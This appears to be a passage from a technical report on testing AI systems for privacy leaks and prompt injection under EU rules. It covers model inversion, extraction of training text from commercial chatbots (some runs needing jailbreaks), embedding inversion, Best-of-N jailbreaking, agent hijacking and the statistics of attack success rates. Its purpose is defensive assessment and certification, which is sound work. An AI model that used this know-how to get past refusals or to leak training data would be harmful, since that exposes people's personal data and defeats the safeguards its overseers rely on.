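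This method also poses a practical problem for System C's provider, which would have to send biometric training photographs to an outside company. It could instead run an open-weight model, such as Qwen2.5-VL, on its own computers. When Ho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of real photographs, it correctly matched 88.51% of pairs showing the same person and wrongly matched 5.50% of pairs showing different people, compared with 93.84% and 4.41% for Gemini. The provider should test its chosen judge in the same way and report any refusals, since ChatGPT-5 refused to answer about four-fifths of the questions until the researchers removed wording about identity.

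People should also check a sample of the reconstructed faces, ideally in a line-up like the one Fredrikson and colleagues used, with "none of these" as an option. The harm is that someone could recognise the person from the reconstruction, so human judgement is the closest measure of it.

The tester then needs to know how often a reconstruction would match by luck. One way is to compare each reconstruction with photographs of somebody else of the same sex and similar age. Suppose the judge matches 30% of reconstructions to the target and 8% to the other person. The attack then accounts for the difference of about 22 percentage points, and the report should give both rates. The tester can also compare the reconstructions with images from a generator that is given the target's age and sex but has no access to System C. If those images score almost as well, the attacker has learned little from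 System C that they didn't already know.

### Stolen templates and hidden scores

An attacker may also be able to turn the templates on the stadium's list of banned people back into images. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes an attacker who has stolen a template and can see the templates the system produces from other photographs. With enough pairs of photographs and templates, the attacker trains a program to turn templates into images. The tester of System C can do the same with public photographs and score the results on volunteers' faces rather than banned spectators' faces.

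*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) ran four kinds of template attack on two face-recognition models. A separate recogniser accepted between 67% and 100% of the reconstructed faces as the right person, depending on the attack. These rates also depend on the match threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) found that attacks generally succeeded less often at stricter thresholds, so the tester has to report the threshold and how often the recogniser wrongly matches two strangers at that setting.

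A reconstructed face that passes the matching threshold may still not look like the right person to a human. For a list of banned spectators, visible likeness matters more, since nobody gains from being mistaken for a banned person. The threshold matters more in a door-entry system, where an attacker could use the reconstructed face to get in.

If a biometric system uses special protection for its templates, that protection needs its own test. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports a high success rate for model inversion attacks against several schemes that use cryptography to protect face templates.

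Hiding confidence scores is also less effective than it once seemed. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, and their attack no longer produced a recognisable face. Later attacks need no scores. When Ho and colleagues re-evaluated one that uses only the model's chosen label, Gemini accepted 72.91% of its reconstructions. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) rebuilds templates from answers of "match" or "no match". If System C's provider moves the model to a server and returns only such answers, it should test with attacks designed for that output, because the 2015 attack would fail and its failure would prove very little. The provider can also slow these attacks by limiting queries per account.

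### Measuring memorised text

The usual test for a language model is *discoverable extraction*. The tester takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the beginning and checks whether it produces the rest. A common version gives the model 50 tokens and requires the next 50 it produces to match the passage exactly.

This test mainly measures what the model has memorised. An outsider usually doesn't have the beginning of a stranger's letter, so the benefits office's provider needs a second test that uses only what an outsider might know, such as a claimant's name and town. The two tests overlap for official letters, because many start with the same standard paragraphs. The tester should cut each letter just before the personal details and ignore matches in the standard text. Otherwise the test could count thousands of passages as "extracted" that reveal nothing about anyone.

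One attempt per letter isn't enough. Most tests make the model choose its most likely token at every step, which gives the same answer each time, but real products usually choose partly at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model matched the training text for 36 tokens, but the correct next token was only its second choice, so the standard test recorded a failure. When tokens were chosen partly at random, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each attempt.

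They propose measuring how many attempts an attacker would need. If the probability of producing the passage in one attempt is q, the probability of producing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a probability p, the attacker therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

At q = 16.2%, an attacker needs 14 attempts for a 90% chance of success. At q = 0.1%, the attacker needs about 2,300, which a program can still make easily if the service doesn't limit queries. Many attempts can be worthwhile because an attacker can often check the results elsewhere, for instance by calling an extracted telephone number.

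A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate q in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the service returns only text, the tester has to generate many answers and count the matches. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general limit for n or p, because a leaked diagnosis does harm that a leaked stock phrase does not, so the letter assistant's provider has to choose its own limit before testing.

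Exact matching also misses leaks that differ slightly from the training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a book passage that the model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. For letters, the tester should search the output for the sensitive details themselves, because a letter with two altered words can still contain the right name and diagnosis.

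Some details will be right by chance, since a model that writes "back pain" in every letter will often be correct. To account for this, the tester can use the same prompts on letters held back from training, and on the purchased model before fine-tuning, and measure the leak as the difference between the results.

To test an image generator, the tester can submit the caption of a training image many times and look for outputs that are nearly identical to each other. If they also match the training image, the model has probably memorised it.

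### What researchers have extracted from deployed models

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini showed that extraction was practical by recovering passages of training text, including people's contact details, from GPT-2, an early language model. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr used a simple repetitive prompt to extract unrelated training text from an earlier version of ChatGPT, although chatbots had seemed safer because developers train them to answer questions rather than continue a text. The longest passage was just over 4,000 characters. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of likely training text.

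Open-weight models allow closer study. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books so thoroughly that a short opening was enough to recover almost the whole text.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first *Harry Potter* book were:

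| Model | Share of the book recovered | Needed a jailbreak | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | About $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, the team tried the attack on a novel published after the models' training had ended, and it failed on every model. All four models have since been superseded.

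GPT-4.1's low figure is partly due to refusals. It refused to continue after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes accepted the same request later. They also found that starting from other chapters could extract different memorised text. A refusal therefore shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion, since the text may still be in the model and a differently worded request may recover it.

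Famous books are an extreme case because they appear in training data many times, in whole or in part, whereas a claimant's letter may appear only once. These results show that safeguards on commercial models can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would reveal a particular letter. Fine-tuning raises the risk that a model will reveal such a letter. It can also make a model reproduce text from its original training, as *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found when fine-tuned commercial models reproduced books. A provider that fine-tunes a purchased model should therefore not rely on the supplier's earlier extraction results.

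### Recovering text from stored embeddings

If System A searches past CVs, it probably stores an *embedding* of each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It finds similar passages by comparing these lists. A company might assume that the numbers are harmless without the original text and protect them less carefully than the CVs.

An attacker who steals an embedding can often reconstruct the text it was made from. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a method called Vec2Text, which guesses the text, calculates the guess's embedding and revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied this method to commercial embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related texts and 24.5%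 of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of one line in a CV. Exact recovery of a whole page would probably be much rarer. Elaasar and Lopes also warn that their figures don't measure how often an attack recovers sensitive details. An attacker might need only a name and an employer, so System A's provider should count recoveries of such details separately.

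According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the reconstruction attacks it reviewed all need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. This requirement gives System A little protection if anyone can buy access to its embedding model. The attacks also need less preparation than before. *ALGEN* (2025) works with a few leaked samples, whereas earlier attacks needed 100,000 to 5 million. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) does not require a new attack model for each embedding model.

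To test this, System A's provider can write a few hundred invented CVs with unique names and employers, process them exactly as the product does, and give only the embeddings to the tester. The tester reports how many names, employers and other details the attack recovers. To measure how many details the attack guesses by chance, the tester can also run it on embeddings assigned to the wrong CVs. The provider should also check that no user, log file or backup exposes the embeddings. If an applicant asks the provider to delete a CV, it has to delete the embeddings too.

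### Defences, and checking that the attack works

Each defence addresses only some of these attacks:

| Attack | Useful defences | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Show bands instead of exact scores | General patterns still allow a guess |
| Class reconstruction | Remove per-person outputs, keep the model on a server, or train on artificial faces | Some attacks need only the model's chosen label |
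| Template inversion | Encrypt the templates and keep the keys elsewhere | The system has to decrypt templates to use them |
| Extraction | Remove duplicates and personal details, train for fewer passes, and filter outputs for training text | Filters can miss reworded passages |
| Embedding inversion | Protect embeddings as strictly as the original text | A thief with the database can work offline |

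Differential privacy can also reduce several of these risks. For System C, the guarantee has to cover all of a person's photographs together, which usually lowers accuracy more than covering each one separately.

The tester can check that an attack isn't faulty or very weak by running it on a model that certainly leaks. For the letter assistant, the provider can train a separate copy on a few invented letters, each repeated fifty times. If the attack can't recover those letters, a clean result on the real assistant is not evidence that it doesn't leak. For System C, the tester can attack a copy trained without defences on data from a small number of volunteers. An attack that passes this check may still miss weaker traces, so a clean result does not justify calling a model anonymous under the data protection board's Opinion 28/2024.

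For the letter assistant, the best defence is to replace every name, address, diagnosis and reference number with an invented one before training. The model can't memorise details that aren't in its training data, and the provider can check the replacement by searching the training files, which takes less work than sending thousands of prompts. Some letters describe circumstances so unusual that a neighbour would recognise the claimant without a name. The provider should have someone read a sample for such cases and leave those letters out.

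## How many attempts are enough and what a result proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get a CV onto System A's shortlist with planted text, and every one fails. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, because an attack that works once in a thousand attempts can easily fail 300 times in a row. The tester can calculate how high the true rate could be, provided every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt's result depends on another's. Real attacks often break both conditions, so the calculation needs corrections.

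### When every attempt fails

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well once n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen in their own patients.

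If 300 attack attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. A test with only 100 attempts can easily miss a real problem. If the true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 will fail.

These limits are deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of them makes the result even more pessimistic. If System A's tester makes 300 failed attempts at each of four forbidden outcomes, adding the four 1% limits gives 4%, which probably overstates the total risk. It is better to report each outcome separately, which also avoids averaging a leaked file with harmless failures.

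The formula also assumes the provider reports every test it runs. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 attempts without a failure. If the provider runs the 300-attempt test 20 times, the chance of at least one clean run is 63%, so the file should include the failed runs too.

### How many tries the attacker gets

The formula for repeated extraction attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, applies to any attack with a fixed chance of success. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. A test of 300 attempts without a success can't rule out a 1% rate, so it is weak evidence that a system would withstand an attacker who can try 100 times.

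| Tries the attacker gets | Chance of at least one success at 1% per try | Failed test attempts needed to show that this chance is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59 |
| 10 | 10% | About 580 |
| 100 | 63% | About 5,800 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | About 58,000 |

The report therefore has to state how many attempts a real attacker gets. An applicant who sends one CV gets one, while someone with a trial account may get hundreds. The employer should also count attempts across all applicants. If it receives 20,000 CVs a year and 1% contain planted text, that is 200 attempts, and a 1% success rate would change about two shortlists a year.

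A safeguard that works on the first try may fail when the same request is repeated. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older language model, without any attack. Their language-model judge found no harmful answers on the first try. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand found one for about 42%.

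The formula fails if the tester applies it to an average over cases of unequal difficulty. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attempts to make an AI assistant carry out five forbidden tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

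Suppose, as an extreme example, that planted text always works for one job advertisement in a hundred and never for the rest. The average success rate is 1%, and it is still 1% after 100 tries on each advertisement. The tester should therefore make several attempts on each case and calculate the chance of success over repeated tries for each one before averaging.

### Small counts in membership inference

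A true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate depends on very few records. Suppose the bank tests its attack on 10,000 customers who were not in System B's training data, and the attack wrongly flags ten of them. The measured false-positive rate is 0.1%, but another sample of the same size might well have produced six or fifteen false positives. The 95% interval for a count of ten runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, so the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

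Uncertainty about the false-positive rate matters for the harm because it affects how often an accusation of membership is right. With a true-positive rate of 5% and 1% of candidates in the training data, 34% of accusations were right. Across the interval for the false-positive rate, that share ranges from 22% to 51%, even if the true-positive rate is exact.

With only 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be a single record, and the interval would run from 0.003% to 0.56%, which is too wide to be useful. With 100,000, it would run from 0.08% to 0.12%. If the bank can't hold back that many customers, it should also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, where 10,000 non-members give 100 false positives and an interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

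### Attempts that are not independent

Testers often produce hundreds of attempts by changing a few words in a handful of templates. If a filter catches one version, it will probably catch the others, so 300 such attempts provide less evidence than 300 unrelated ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate is meaningful only if either the attack or the system's response varies at random between attempts. If System A always gives the same answer to the same CV, submitting that CV 300 times counts as one attempt.

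Survey statisticians handle a similar problem with an effective sample size:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per template, and ρ is the correlation between attempts from the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all succeed or all fail). For 300 attempts from ten templates, m is 30. If ρ is 0.1, the effective number is 77 and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. If ρ is 1, the effective number is ten and the limit is 26%.

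A test in which no attempt succeeds can't be used to estimate the correlation ρ. The tester can estimate ρ by running the same attempts with the defences off, but it may differ when they are on. Using many templates is better than relying on the correction.

Attempts by the same person are also related, because someone who finds a promising idea will try many versions of it. CAISI describes a public contest with more than 250,000 attacks from over 400 participants, or roughly 600 each on average. The number of participants therefore matters as much as the number of attacks.

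An adaptive attacker also breaks the condition that every attempt has the same chance of success, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. The tester should then count whole searches, each started from scratch. If 20 searches of 500 attempts each all fail, treating them as 10,000 independent attempts gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the success rate per attempt. The correct calculation counts 20 searches and gives an upper limit of 14% per search.

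Even that limit applies only to searches of the same kind. When CAISI's testers developed new attacks for a particular model, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%, measured on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks. More attempts with the existing attack would have given a more precise estimate of its own success rate without showing that new attacks could succeed far more often.

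### Predicting success over more attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) drew attention to how effective simple repetition can be. The attack repeatedly makes small random changes to a forbidden request, such as altering characters, until one version works. Its success rate kept rising in a fairly regular way with more attempts, so researchers have since tried to predict the results of large tests from small ones.

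Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies between cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of cases in which at least one of n attempts succeeds, their prediction for a larger number N is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

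The tester estimates α from the successes in each case. A higher α means that success rises faster with more attempts. For example, if attacks succeed in 20% of cases after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 60%. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict those for 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

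*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a regular pattern, so predicting far beyond the number of attempts in the test is risky. The method also can't extrapolate from a test in which no attack succeeded, because estimating α requires some successes. A provider can use the method to plan a larger test or to show that a known weakness would get worse, but an assessor should not accept it as proof that a system would withstand more attempts.

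### Correcting for judge errors

A success rate also depends on what the tester counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 answers they examined from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

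Language-model judges make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The test was a hard one, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. But those flagged answers determine the attack success rate, so the finding is still a serious warning.

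When one flagged answer is enough to count a case as a successful attack, a judge's small errors add up. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, would report success in 39.5% of cases with 50 answers each, even if no attack had worked.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give it as

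true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of successful attempts that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of failed ones that it does not flag. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 of System A's summaries for other applicants' details and flags 60, or 6%. On a sample that people have labelled, it flags 180 of 200 real leaks and clears 190 of 200 harmless summaries, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%, so most of the 60 flags were probably false alarms.

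The corrected figure is still uncertain, because 200 harmless summaries are too few to measure the specificity precisely. Lee and colleagues' method, which accounts for this uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of 0% to 4.8%. The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the labelled sample as in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changed with the attack and the model under attack, so people should label outputs from the provider's own test.

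With only 60 flags, it is easier for a person to read all the flagged summaries. The person should also read a random sample of the other 940 to look for leaks the judge missed. If a sample of 300 contains no leaks, the 3/n limit applies again, and at most about 1% of the unflagged summaries contain a leak.

### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison of attack success rates is sound only if both rates describe comparable quantities and both tests measure them accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one of the paper's examples, researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival. Their attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request succeeded, while the rival got only one answer per request.

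Extra tries can account for most of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 up to 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers highly random, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though that study used a different judge to score the answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat another by 64% to 32%, but lost by 16% to 66% when they changed how many tries each attack had and how one of them searched.

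Test results can be inaccurate even if both tests use the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers defeat half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other, the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

System A's provider therefore can't conclude much from a supplier's success rate of 2% and its own rate of 15%. It can compare two versions of its product if these conditions are the same for both:

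- the forbidden outcome and the CVs
- whether the rate counts attempts, or cases with at least one success
- the number of tries per case and the attacker's access
- the judge, with its error rates measured separately for each version

For an adaptive attack, the tester should use the same search method and budget for every version but has to run a new search against each one.

### What the provider may claim

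An attack that succeeds again when the tester repeats it proves a weakness, however many other attempts failed. A test with no successes only puts an upper bound on how often the attacks tried, or others produced in the same way, would succeed against that version of the system.

A results statement for System A could read as follows, with invented figures:

> The testers attacked version 2.4 of System A with the language model, file converter, prompts and filters that customers receive. They knew how the defences worked and saw exact scores through a trial account, but had no access to the model's parameters. For the shortlist, they ran 200 separate automated searches of 100 tries each on practice CVs, then placed the best text from each search in a new CV. The new CV reached the shortlist in 30 of 200 cases (15%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 21%), compared with 10 cases (5%, interval 2%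 to 9%) for harmless text of the same length. The difference is 10 percentage points (interval 4 to 16). With the defences off, fresh searches of the same kind succeeded in 74 of 200 cases (37%, interval 30% to 44%). The testers took these results directly from the rankings, without a judge. In 300 further searches, they tried to make a summary reveal another applicant's details. An automatic judge, which detects about 90% of leaks, found none, so the success rate for searches of this kind is below about 1.1% at 95% confidence. The testers also sent every forbidden command directly to the surrounding software, which refused all of them. Two specialists, working 40 hours each, found a text that moved one CV from 31st place to 4th in eight of ten runs, and version 2.4 still has this weakness. The results do not cover other attack methods, longer searches or later versions of the model.

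The 1.1% comes from dividing the usual limit of 1% for 300 searches by the judge's sensitivity of 90%. If the provider measured that sensitivity on only 100 real leaks, the true figure could be as low as 82%, which would raise the limit to 1.2%.

Reporting only that "System A resisted 85% of attacks" would mislead readers, because they couldn't tell that each attack had 100 practice tries, that harmless text also reached the shortlist in 5% of cases, or that two people found a text that usually works.

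### Three kinds of pass mark

Article 9(8) requires the provider to set its thresholds before testing. One option is *zero tolerance*, under which a single confirmed case of a named outcome fails the system. This suits outcomes that ordinary software can block completely, such as e-mailing an applicant's file to an outside address. For outcomes that depend on the language model, weaker testing makes a system more likely to pass. If attacks on a system have a true success rate of 0.5%, it would pass a test of 100 attempts 61% of the time, but a test of 1,000 less than 1% of the time. A zero-tolerance rule therefore needs a minimum number of attempts and a description of how the tester must produce them.

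A *rate limit* allows some successful attacks. The provider should compare the limit with the upper bound of the confidence interval, because the measured rate alone can be low by luck. Suppose the limit is 2%. Three successes in 300 independent attempts give a measured rate of 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%, so the system fails. Three in 400 give an upper bound of about 1.9%, so it passes. Providers therefore have a reason to run larger tests, since with more attempts a system can pass despite a few successes. The limit must be set for a specific number of tries per case, because 2% after one try is a far weaker result than 2% after 100.

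The third option is a *comparison with an undefended baseline*, for example a rule that the defences must prevent at least half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Such a rule favours systems that are highly vulnerable without defences. A product whose attack success rate falls from 90% to 30% would pass, while one whose rate falls from 6% to 5% would fail despite being much safer.

System A should fail after one confirmed case of a forbidden message, forbidden file access or a leak of another applicant's details. The test for leaks should include at least 300 separate searches, so that finding none is informative. For the shortlist, the provider should set a limit on the difference in rates between planted and harmless text, and use the undefended baseline only to check that its attacks were strong enough. In the example statement, that difference could be as high as 16 percentage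 points, so the system would fail any limit below 16.

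## How deep the testing should go

A limit such as 2% on successful attacks means little until somebody decides how hard the testers must try. Testing depth is the attacker effort that a test represents: knowledge, skill, time, computing power and number of attempts. The AI Act leaves it open. A regulator that wanted to settle it could:

- name the attacks that every provider must run
- set a numerical pass mark
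- fix the amount of tester time
- rate attackers by their skill, time and other resources, and require systems to withstand anyone up to a certain rating
- order an exercise that imitates the most likely attackers, based on current intelligence about them
- let providers choose their own depth and justify it against the state of the art

### Named attacks and pass marks

A list of named attacks sets the same tests for every provider. A small company can plan its testing from the list, and an assessor can easily check that each test took place. How well the list would work depends on how fast the attacks change.

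If a regulator published a list of test injections for System A, the job-application screener, it would be out of date almost at once. Developers would train their models on the list, and every product would soon pass. Those products could still be vulnerable, because Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of injections.

A list of named attacks suits System B, the credit-scoring model, much better. Researchers published the likelihood-ratio attack in 2021 and still use it as a benchmark, so a rule that named it and set a minimum number of shadow models could last for years. For System C, the stadium's face-recognition model, the list would have to specify the image generator as well as the inversion attack, because the attack's success depends heavily on the generator.

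Conventional security schemes repeat their vulnerability searches because lists of known vulnerabilities go out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed before the final version of their report. An AI scheme could copy this rule, but its testers would also have to read research papers, because many new attacks on AI models first appear there.

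A numerical pass mark makes it clear when a system has failed. But if the rule for System A sets a 2% limit and nothing else, the provider with the least skilled testers has the best chance of passing. The mark is harder to game for System B, provided the rule specifies the attack, the false-positive rate and how the bank selects non-members. For System C, the rule would also have to specify the judge, since a different judge can greatly change the measured success rate.

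No single robustness threshold would suit every high-risk system. Tamponi and colleagues argue that tolerance thresholds depend on where a system is used and should be stricter where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. The type of error matters too. In their examples, a filter that selects safe videos for children should reject some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters. The type of error also matters for a filter that detects planted instructions, because a false alarm harms an honest applicant.

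### How Common Criteria rates an attacker

Common Criteria, the evaluation method behind the EU's EUCC certificates, describes the attacker instead of listing attacks. The evaluator looks for ways to break the product and then scores how much each successful attack demands of the person carrying it out. The method's handbook, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), gives these points:

| Factor | Points |
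|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month; 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months respectively; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several different fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, shared under a confidentiality agreement 3, restricted to certain teams 7, known to only a few people 11 |
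| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, less than a day 1, less than a month 4, a month or more 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, specially made 7, several kinds of specially made equipment 9 |

The window of opportunity can also depend on how many copies of the product the attacker needs. The evaluator treats an attack as impossible in a particular setting if the attacker could never get enough access there, for example because the attack takes two weeks and the customer changes a key every week.

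The factors can replace one another. An expert may need a day where a layman needs a month, and a free tool from the internet may let the layman do the expert's work. The evaluator adds up the points and compares the total with the level of resistance the manufacturer has claimed, from 1 to 5:

| Points for a successful attack | Attacker it takes | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 to 5 |
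| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A product fails if a single attack within the claimed range succeeds. If the manufacturer claims level 5, for example, a successful attack rated at 21 points fails the product. The evaluator reports a successful attack rated at 26 points as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

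Common Criteria illustrates the scoring with a computer terminal that users unlock with a number of four to six digits. The number cannot repeat a digit or be a simple run such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 four-digit numbers. A lockout after six failures limits an attacker to about one guess a minute, so finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or just under 42 hours. A layman could do this within days, using standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The handbook gives the attack a score of 1, and although its table seems to add another point for access, the terminal fails at every level with either total.

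The handbook states that nobody has proved the point values mathematically, and it allows evaluators to adjust them for particular technologies. It also leaves out the attacker's motivation, because motivation is hard to turn into a probability. However, the method does give evaluators a stopping point. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security notes that they need not test for attacks that would take a stronger attacker than the one assumed. Article 15 sets no such limit for AI providers, so they can't tell when they have tested enough.

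### Rating attacks on the three systems

These illustrative scores use the Common Criteria table for one attack on each system:

| Factor | System A: an applicant practises on a trial account | System B: a broker trains shadow models on similar records | System C: a thief reconstructs a face from copied software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A week: 1 | Two weeks: 2 | A week: 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
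| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Confidential details of the model: 3 | Public, since the copy contains the rest: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Less than a day at the stadium computer: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | A specially trained face generator: 4 |
| Total | 4 (Basic) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) |

The single-success rule would fail System A at every level if the applicant's attack worked even once. It would also fail almost any product in which a language model reads strangers' text, because a week of practice will usually produce a passage that works at least some of the time. The rule therefore wouldn't help a regulator tell good products of this kind from bad ones. It is still right for actions that ordinary software can block. For changes to the ranking, the regulator should use the rating to specify which attackers the testers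 must imitate, and then limit how often those attackers may succeed.

Common Criteria does not include success rates in its scoring of attacks. Evaluators may depart from the basic score when an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, which is exceptional for most products but normal for a language model. They may also estimate the difficulty of completing an attack instead of carrying it out in full. This works for a lock with a known number of combinations, but it is unsafe for prompt injection because small changes of wording can decide whether the injected text works. The tester therefore has to run the attack.

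The table also has no factor for data, which matters for System B because the broker needs records similar to the bank's own. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about how to score them. One who treats the records as information restricted to certain teams would award 7 points for knowledge instead of 3, for a total of 15. The same attack would then require a Moderate attacker, and a product claiming level 3 would pass instead of failing.

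ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has already adapted the table's factors to a single type of product in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). A version for AI could add a factor for the data an attacker needs and state how to count queries.

The assessment should also separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), since replaced by a newer edition, scores the two phases separately and then adds the points. Adding them would hide the danger for System A. The first applicant may spend a week finding a passage that works, but if she posts it online, the next thousand need only a minute each. A regulator should therefore consider the effort of repetition by itself when judging how many people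 could be harmed.

### Fixing the testers' time

Some certification schemes fix the time and workload of an evaluation in advance. EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (CEN, 2022), describes how to evaluate a product this way. It leaves the number of days to whoever runs the scheme, who first assesses the risks in the sector, decides which attackers matter at each assurance level and chooses the tasks. The three levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high", come from the Cybersecurity Act. A manufacturer may assess itself only at "basic", and penetration testing, in which evaluators try to break in, is compulsory at "high".

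France has used this approach since 2008, when it began trials of a first-level security certificate, the CSPN. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, now runs the scheme. ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2023) raised the maximum workload to 60 person-days. Evaluators check the product against its description, but they study design documents as little as possible and put most of their effort into attacks.

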